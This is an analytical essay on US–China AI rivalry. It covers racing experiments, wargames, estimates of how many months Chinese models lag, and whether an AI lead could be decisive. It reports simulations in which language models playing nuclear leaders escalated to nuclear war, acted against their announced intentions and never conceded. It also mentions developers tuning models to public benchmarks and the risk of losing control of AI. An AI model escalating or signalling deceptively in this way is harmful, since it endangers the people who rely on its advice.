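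The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the model. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were more likely than followers to choose it again. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the behaviour that produced it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

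The experiment is even less informative about misperception, because the screen showed both players' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last moves. Only the length of the race was uncertain, so no player could have raced because they mistakenly believed the rival was close behind.

Choosing Unsafe when behind could be a correct response to the rules. A player who was certain to lose could not suffer a setback, so Unsafe brought extra points at no risk. A lagging AI company that expects to fail unless it gambles may be in a similar position, but a state whose reckless development could kill its own citizens along with everyone else would not be. The experiment had no shared catastrophe of the kind in Tan's model, and its maximum bonus of £5 was far smaller than the stakes in either case.

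### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and extended the race to as many as five players. They also tested whether each model understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race.

Some models could recite the rules but had trouble tracking the race or calculating their expected earnings. Their choices could also change when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or relabeled the two answers without changing the game. Models that chose Unsafe at similar overall rates often responded quite differently to risk, to their opponents and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

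The models therefore illustrate misperception better than the human participants did. A model that has lost track of the score may act as if it were behind when it is ahead, even though it has all the information it needs. But Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants, and they limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. Even if a model played Unsafe as often as people did on average, that would not show that it did so for the same reasons.

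### Wargames about AI rivalry

In a wargame, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. Wargames are much less controlled than laboratory experiments but closer to the situation that worries governments. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes early plays of Breakwater, a game about the rivalry between the United States and China over AGI. RAND's researchers use it to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, and how beliefs about the path and timing of AI development affect the risks that players accept. Few studies address false windows so directly, but RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses that still need testing.

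Intelligence Rising, an older game, usually has four teams playing governments and technology companies. In 2024, its developers reported what facilitators had noticed in 43 games over four years. The companies generally ended up racing each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers said their concern about this had grown over time.

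Those attacks resemble the preventive wars of earlier centuries, but the game cannot show how likely they are. Its designers, who also want to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, put the players in conditions much like a race, so it is not surprising that a race emerges. The observations come from facilitators recalling many sessions, and a missile strike is easier to remember than an uneventful session.

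The clearest example of window thinking comes from another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials took part in six sessions in 2025, playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in emergencies. They learned that China had built an AI system that was rapidly fixing the weaknesses American spies had used to enter Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and the evidence pointed to Beijing but was not conclusive.

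Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, a choice several described as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, and some thought this could justify risking retaliation. They also complained that they had no reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American systems had come.

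The scenario told these players that American access was disappearing, so they were right that the window for using it was closing. But to see this as a window for preventing lasting Chinese superiority, they also had to believe that the system would bring such superiority and that sabotage would stop it, and they had little evidence for either. The visible deadline may have made the more doubtful window seem equally real. Or they may have understood the difference and thought the danger large enough to justify a gamble. A general account of what players said is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

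The format of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises pushes players towards urgency. Each exercise presents an acute crisis for American security that is also a sign of a coming AI transformation (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). This is a sensible way to find gaps in government plans, but it doesn't test whether officials would see a crisis at all. The *Infinite Potential* report on 26 games held from June 2025 to February 2026, including the Cyber Surprise scenario, accordingly concentrates on the preparations and abilities that players thought they would need.

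### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended.

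GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's typical peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline, although it escalated about as far in both conditions.

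In one game GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign shortly before the deadline. Random accidents that Payne had built into the simulation raised this to all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. In another game Claude was close to total victory one turn before the end and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

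In these games the losing side's window was real, because the rules made defeat at the deadline final and a losing player gained nothing by waiting. The leading side made the mistake. It had watched its opponent hold back for many turns and did not consider what the opponent would do when it ran out of time. A government with a growing AI lead could make the same error about a rival that has so far only protested.

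Payne also reports that models used the logic of closing windows in every game about a rising and a declining power. But Claude noted in one explanation that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so it had read about the window in its instructions rather than inferring it from the balance of power. This makes the result less impressive, but it suggests that a language model advising a government might accept a claim of urgency in its briefing without checking it.

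The effect of the deadlines is also less certain than the large swings suggest. Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios instead of testing the same scenario with and without one, so other differences between the scenarios might explain some of the change. The samples were also small. GPT-5.2 played four open-ended games and eight with deadlines, and a swing as large as the one between them would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference.

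Another simulation produced much calmer behaviour. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. The players avoided escalation until the researchers gave one of them an explicit objective. League and Dawson ran the game only a few times, but the result raises the possibility that the instruction to win matters more than any tendency of the models to see closing windows.

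### From players to leaders

Language models are doubtful stand-ins for leaders in a nuclear crisis. In roughly 650 choices, Payne's models never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba would have counted as a concession. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of Cold War wargames and found that the American officials and experts who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models, by contrast, used at least tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games.

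Experienced human players are a better guide, but they still know that nobody will die. Some may be bolder than they would be in office, and others may be more careful because their colleagues are watching. Games can also end too soon. A game about the Cuban missile crisis lasting one afternoon would have recorded only the advisers' early support for an air strike, and might have led its organisers to expect a war.

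Wargames are better at revealing arguments and missing information than at predicting decisions. In the Cyber Surprise sessions, some experienced players turned to sabotage while admitting that they did not know how strong the rival was. To test whether such people overestimate windows, organisers would have to secretly set the true size of the rival's lead, give the teams imperfect reports about it, and collect written estimates before each decision. They could also run the same crisis with a real window for some teams and a false one for others. If both groups attacked equally often, the players would be responding to the feeling of urgency rather than to the evidence.

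## Measurements of how large AI leads are and how long they last

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game complained that they had no reliable intelligence about how advanced either side's AI was. Real governments know somewhat more, because developers release many of their models and anyone can test them. In late 2026, most overall estimates put China's best models six or seven months behind America's. But estimates of the lag for one prominent Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranged from six weeks to six months, a wide range for a government deciding whether it has time to act.

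### From test scores to months

Analysts test models from both countries on the same benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and combine each model's results into a single score. They then plot the scores against release dates to find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. The time since then is the follower's lag.

Suppose the leading country releases models scoring 140 in January, 145 in May and 150 in September, and the follower releases one scoring 145 in December. The follower is seven months behind. If its model scores 147 instead, none of the leader's models matches it exactly. The lag is then seven months measured from the May model, three months measured from the September model, or about five and a half months if we assume the leader's scores rose steadily between the two. Each answer is defensible, so published estimates can differ even when analysts agree on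 every score.

The research group Epoch AI repeats this kind of calculation for every day since 2023, treating models within one point of each other as equal. In its data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Part of that range comes from the timing of releases, because the lag drops on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Estimates made in the week of a big Chinese release therefore tend to be lower than average.

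Scores also need a common scale, since solving 60% of an easy test may take less ability than solving 40% of a hard one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each model. If *θ* is a model's ability and *δ* is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of solving the task is

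*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI scores models on a scale where 200 more points roughly triple a model's odds of solving any given task. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. By this formula, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve about 40% of the time a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time.

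To convert a lead in months into a difference in ability, we need to know how fast the leader is improving. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one.

The effect is stronger for cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can reliably complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every eight months, then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a follower six months behind can handle ten-hour tasks, the leader can handle 17-hour tasks at the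 first rate and 24-hour tasks at the second. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that China is fewer months behind than before, but that each month now represents more progress.

A lead can be measured in time or in ability, and which measure matters depends on what the leader plans to do. A developer that wants to use its lead for safety testing needs months, while a government that hopes to overpower a rival's defences needs a large advantage in ability. Faster progress can shorten a lead in time while increasing the difference in ability.

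All these methods are backward-looking, but the leader usually wants to know how long the follower will need to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates both lags for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 was about five months behind, based on a preliminary version of its Epoch score. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April, scored well above it. The trend in Chinese models would not reach Mythos's estimated score until March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% interval of about nine to 14 months. This forecast extends a fitted line and would be wrong if Chinese progress sped up or slowed down. It suggests that a leader that has just made a large jump may have about twice as long as the usual figure implies.

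### The estimates for 2026

In an evaluation published in May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Epoch AI got a lower figure for a slightly different comparison, between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. The two comparisons largely overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American models are closed. From January to May 2026, open models were four months behind on average, counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. If the open model must score higher to count, the average lag is six months. Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The same data therefore give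 a lag of four to nearly seven months, depending on how it is measured.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict all this. It found that the gap between the top US and Chinese models had largely closed, to 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford had reported a lower figure in April.

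A small percentage difference between two models' scores can correspond to a long gap in time. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 scores 158, a difference of about 5%, yet OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The zero point of such an index is also arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the percentage difference to less than 1% without changing anything about the models.

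Many people then concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of everyday usefulness, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but by September it ranked ninth. The following estimates describe its lag when it came out. The 95-day figure is from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose tracker of open models HeadTopics describes in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

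| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 months | scaling01 |
| Fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index | 95 days | HeadTopics |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Epoch's index, fitted trends | 6.1 months | scaling01 |

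Raschka dates a model from when its developer publishes the weights, which Moonshot planned to do 11 days after announcing Kimi K3. This explains part of the difference, but the choice of index explains more. Even on Epoch's index, Kimi K3's score was uncertain, with a 90% interval from about 154 to 158. American models with scores at the two ends of that interval came out in December 2025 and April 2026, so the lag could have been anything from three to seven months, a range nearly as large as the lead itself.

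Estimates from the autumn fell near the middle of this range. In October, Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Epoch's latest figure was six to seven months and that the gap might grow to nine. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gave a figure of six and a half months. Raschka's tracker is again the outlier. It shows Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matching an American model released only 64 days earlier.

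### Public tests and private tests

V4 looked two months behind in DeepSeek's own results and eight months behind in CAISI's. The two evaluations differ mainly in their choice of tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. Two of the benchmarks were not public. CAISI still had to decide what to include, and it weights five fields equally, so cyberattacks and abstract reasoning together make up 40% of the score.

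Two of its software tests show how much this matters. On a well-known public benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 81% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 solved 74%. On a private one, in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 78% and 44%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4's on the public test and 4.5 times on the private one. The tests measure somewhat different skills, but we would expect a contrast this large if DeepSeek had prepared its model for the public test.

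Epoch finds some evidence that open models generally do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks their developers may optimise harder for public ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected the same of Kimi K3, which was strong on benchmarks but brittle elsewhere. The newsletter Interconnects, in *GLM-5.3*, objects that optimising for public benchmarks is standard practice across the industry, and that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It considers the published scores of Chinese models genuine, but accepts that a model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American competitors. If all developers tune their models to public benchmarks, the scores misrepresent relative strength only to the extent that some developers do it more than others.

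Easy tests also make models look equal. DeepSeek V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics competitions. Both models scored at least 95% on each, so even a far better model could have scored at most five points higher.

### Different skills

A single figure also averages over skills in which China is level and skills in which it is far behind. CAISI (2025) found both in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but 40% on a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

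Kimi K3's profile was similar. It led all other models at building web pages and matched the best at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that helps with AI research. It was still behind an American model seven months older in advanced mathematics. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, none of which tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them.

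British and American government testers filled that gap a week after the announcement. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than the 24% of the strongest earlier open model but significantly below the leading American models. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the best American models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so these results show the models' full ability, which ordinary users of the public versions would not get.

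In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the best open model before Kimi K3 was four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the second figure less reliable because it is based on fewer tests. This range of four to seven months is down from six to ten for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had been closing until then.

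### Models that nobody outside can test

Analysts date a model by its release, but its developer has it earlier. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that unreleased models add about two months to the American lead, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

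The two-month figure is a personal judgement, and the difference in habits may be shrinking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk. If Chinese developers start keeping their strongest models private, public tests will make China look weaker than it is. Analysts could then repeat the CIA's mistake about the Soviet bomb by relying on the available data and overlooking work hidden from them.

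### How much of China's progress depends on America's

A six-month pause by the United States would erase a six-month lead only if China kept advancing at the same speed. Part of Chinese progress seems to come from copying American models, so a pause might slow China too.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that American companies discover new skills through costly trial and error, and that a follower can use such data to train on the results, a method called distillation. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model.

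ChinaTalk describes how the think tank IFP tried to estimate how many months this help is worth. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. The past relationship between compute and ability suggests that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks other forms of following add a little more. For instance, a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data much more cheaply, and it knows which research ideas worked. On this view, China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. That gap is within the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

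The remaining 6.5 months agree well with the measured gap, but IFP had little evidence about distillation, so the agreement may be partly luck. China also has strengths of its own. For example, more than half of the world's top AI researchers come from there, though many of them work in America. The estimate should soon become easier to test. Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but warns that attackers will find ways around them. If the defences hold and distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, the gap should widen noticeably in 2027. If the gap does not widen even though the defences hold, that would suggest Chinese companies needed less help from distillation than their rivals believed.

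tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, conclude that anyone considering a slowdown should ask what the gap would be during the slowdown. A follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader does. A follower that was about to overtake on its own would not. The usual lag in months is the same in both cases.

### Compute as a lead of its own

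If two countries have equally good models, the one with more compute still has an advantage because it can run more copies at once or run them faster. With 16 times the compute and equally efficient models, the United States could run 16 times as many AI researchers or hackers. Benchmarks of individual models don't measure this difference.

However, the models are not equally efficient. AISI found that on cyber tasks both models reliably solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28. Prices include profit margins and sometimes subsidies, so the real difference in computing cost is probably smaller than a factor of 45. But a country with cheap models can make up for some of its shortage of chips, at least on tasks those models can do.

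A lead in advanced chips also takes longer to close than a lead in benchmark scores, because a country that is short of chips has to build or buy them, while one good model release can remove several months of lag. In July 2026, the United States still had the advantage in chips that had produced most of its lead, although someone who looked only at benchmarks might have concluded that the lead was gone.

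### Whether China has caught up

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3's announcement, argued that China had closed a gap that American leaders had been reassured to see estimated at six to 12 months. Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of web coding. In the broader rankings, it was ahead of a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. The trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index support this view, as they show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027.

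The trend lines never cross on Epoch's index. It is the better guide to general ability because it gives more weight to hard tests that separate strong models, while the Artificial Analysis index is more useful for deciding which model a business should buy. thezvi called Kimi K3 a very good model but judged it to be at least four months behind, and most likely six. It is reasonable to claim that China has caught up in some kinds of coding, but the evidence favours a gap of several months in general ability and especially in cyberattacks.

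In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people still believe China is catching up, despite measurements that keep showing it behind, because they combine the benchmarks with other supposed advantages and mistake ambitions for achievements. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though people point to famous researchers who returned to China. A lack of advanced chips limits China's AI companies, even though the country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. American analysts made a similar mistake about the missile gap when they assumed the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could.

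Qian's argument is strongest when applied to who has the best models. She sets aside the spread of AI through the economy, where a country with slightly weaker models could gain more by using them widely. A government can also rationally worry about a rival whose lag nobody can measure to within three months. But she is right that if no measurement can reduce a government's fear, any lead will seem too small and the government will always think its window is about to close.

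### How long an exclusive ability lasts

The average lag may matter less than how long only one actor can do something important. Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example. When Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, it was far better at cyberattacks than expected from AISI's earlier trends. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI found that it also substantially exceeded those trends. Anthropic's closest competitor was therefore about two weeks behind in releasing a model with a comparable jump. Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since February, but OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before its release, so nobody outside the companies knows how long Anthropic was the only one with this capability.

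Open models have taken much longer. In June, AISI official Andrew Strait said they might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have similar cyber skills (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI later gave a range of four to seven months, but warned against using it to predict when open models would match Mythos, because they had not yet had to copy a jump that large. Counted from April, the range would have put a match between August and November.

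The first sign that a Chinese model might match Mythos came in July, 100 days after Mythos launched, when Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models succeeded in six and seven. In December, eight months after the launch, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equal of Mythos "within months". If none existed by then, the backward-looking lag did underestimate how long others would take to catch up.

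So an American company may be the only one with an ability for weeks, while the United States may be the only country with it for most of a year. The same model therefore gives a company worried about domestic competitors a much shorter window than it gives a government worried about China. AISI sees the longer window as a chance for defenders with access to closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

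A second example comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They informed the US government first, withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

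If only one company had made such a discovery, it could in principle have read messages that everyone else thought were secure. Two companies did so at close to the same time, which suggests that leading developers with similar models tend to find similar things. But the statement gives no dates for the discoveries, so one company may have been months ahead of the other, and they may not have found the same weaknesses. It also gives no information about China. A government that wanted to use such a weakness for spying would keep it secret, so the public cases will mostly be those in which the discoverer chose to give up its advantage.

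The announcement may itself shorten the time that only one developer has this capability. Soviet physicists benefited from knowing that an atomic bomb could work, and researchers elsewhere now know that some widely used cryptography has flaws that AI can find. The intended victims can also end the advantage by changing their cryptography, without making the same discovery. The flaws do not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. For anyone hoping to exploit the flaws against them, the date of the switch matters more than how far behind the next developer is.

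## Analyses of whether an AI lead could be decisive

A lead of six or seven months is decisive if the leader can disarm every rival before any of them catches up. If the leader gains only better software and a few improved weapons in that time, a government that stakes its future on the lead is relying on a decisive window that does not exist.

The best-known case that a lead would be decisive is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. It argues that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, shares many of his premises but not this recommendation. It predicts that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to win outright, and argues that this threat could keep the peace.

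### The argument for dominance

The argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over much of AI research, so progress speeds up.
2. Faster progress turns a lead of months into a large gap in ability.
3. The leader uses the gap to build new weapons or cyber tools.
4. These tools prevent nuclear retaliation, so rivals can no longer resist.

Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from "substantially superhuman AI systems", and that the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. In his view, better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

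Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely less on any particular weapon. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico: if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless against it as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. Smallpox and many local allies also helped the Spanish win, which makes the precedent less clear.

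### Whether progress would run away

AI research will accelerate only if research speed grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to develop its next generation of AI, and each new generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, development times fall from 12 months to nine, then to just under seven, and keep falling. If each takes three times as much work, they rise to 18 months and then 27.

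In the accelerating case, a follower that stays six months behind the leader falls further behind in ability. It is one generation behind after 21 months, two after 40 months and five after 46 months. In the slowing case, it is usually on the same generation as the leader.

It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that additional compute and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. They add that AI could also discover more efficient ways to train models, and that returns to such progress might not diminish in the same way. Rendall and colleagues say the large role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress of this kind. But AI would be helping with research in both cases,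 so this evidence does not show whether the acceleration will last.

Even a large gap in AI capability might not be enough for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that believers in dominance seem to imagine a level of AI that can overpower everyone with weaker AI, including a rival just one level below. Dominance might instead require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Delaney, who takes the possibility of dominance seriously, also thinks it depends on the gap in ability, so reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States dominant.

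*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that superintelligence could be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that the leader would be most likely to lose control of its AI in such an intelligence explosion. This risk is a good reason not to rush, but it doesn't show that a lead can't be decisive. A leader that kept control, through luck or care, would still have its advantage, and a rival would have to plan for that possibility.

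### Whether followers could steal the difference

A follower could close the gap by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five security levels, of which only the highest protects against top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. If companies stay that vulnerable, one successful theft could erase most of a lead that took years to build.

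RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) weakens this argument. It describes data centres for running finished AI models that would protect them from the hackers of advanced states, partly with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. It finds that developers could build these centres now with proven technology. But somebody has to pay for them before the theft happens, and they would not protect copies of the models kept elsewhere, such as those that researchers use during development.

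Stolen models would be less useful to a country with few chips. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from being competitive even if it had the same models as the United States. If AI does most of the research, a country that can run 16 times as many AI researchers as its rival could pull ahead again soon after a theft. Theft is therefore a strong objection to claims of a permanent lead in models, but a weaker objection to claims of a lasting lead in AI as a whole.

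### Turning better AI into military power

Even a large, secure lead in AI has to be turned into something soldiers or spies can use. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe examine how long this took for earlier technologies. Their main case is electricity, which they call a general-purpose technology because it changed nearly every industry. They argue that such technologies affect military power broadly but only after a long delay, and that countries with a strong industrial base in the technology benefit most.

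The economic historian Paul David documented a similar delay in American factories. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about half of the factories' mechanical power by 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. Owners had arranged their factories around a central steam engine and gained little from electricity until they rebuilt them.

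A follower seven months behind trails by 2% of the process if AI takes 30 years to transform a military, and by 19% if it takes three years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Ding and Dafoe to argue that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics would limit how fast anyone could build them.

Believers in fast progress reply that self-improving AI would break these historical patterns. Unlike electricity, advanced AI might plan the new factory, train the staff and operate the machines. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if developers keep scaling up AI. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become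 over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

If research ran at ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of research at the normal pace. But the leader would still have only seven months to build, test and deploy what its AI had designed. The political scientist James Fearon thinks most of the delay would occur in these steps. He writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and training exercises, and that an organisation has to settle thousands of small decisions on which its members disagree.

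History cannot settle this dispute. Ding's evidence makes rapid military transformation less likely, but it comes from technologies that could not carry out their own adoption. The argument that AI could do so is most convincing for cyber tools, which need no new factories, and least convincing for the thousands of interceptors per missile that Aschenbrenner describes.

### Whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation

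To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the AI leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before it could use them, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AI could make either possible.

Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the larger economy usually had the advantage. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares major wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of escalation. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. So in his view, even enormous economic growth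 from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an attack that nobody could fully rehearse. The defender could add decoys, randomize its movements, or move its submarines to large inland lakes, where enemy forces could not hunt them. A cyberattack might disable the systems that control the weapons, but probably only for a while, and the defender could isolate those systems further from outside networks.

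If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. But strikes and defences work better together than Fearon suggests by treating them separately. If missile defence also stops 90% of whatever survives, each launcher has only a 0.1% chance of getting a missile through, and the chance that no missile gets through is 90%.

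The attacker would also have to trust these figures without having tested the system in war. If it sees a further 10% chance that a shared flaw would make the whole plan fail, its chance of success falls to 81%, leaving a 19% chance of losing at least one city. A cautious government would not take that risk to gain an advantage, but a government that already expected a nuclear attack might.

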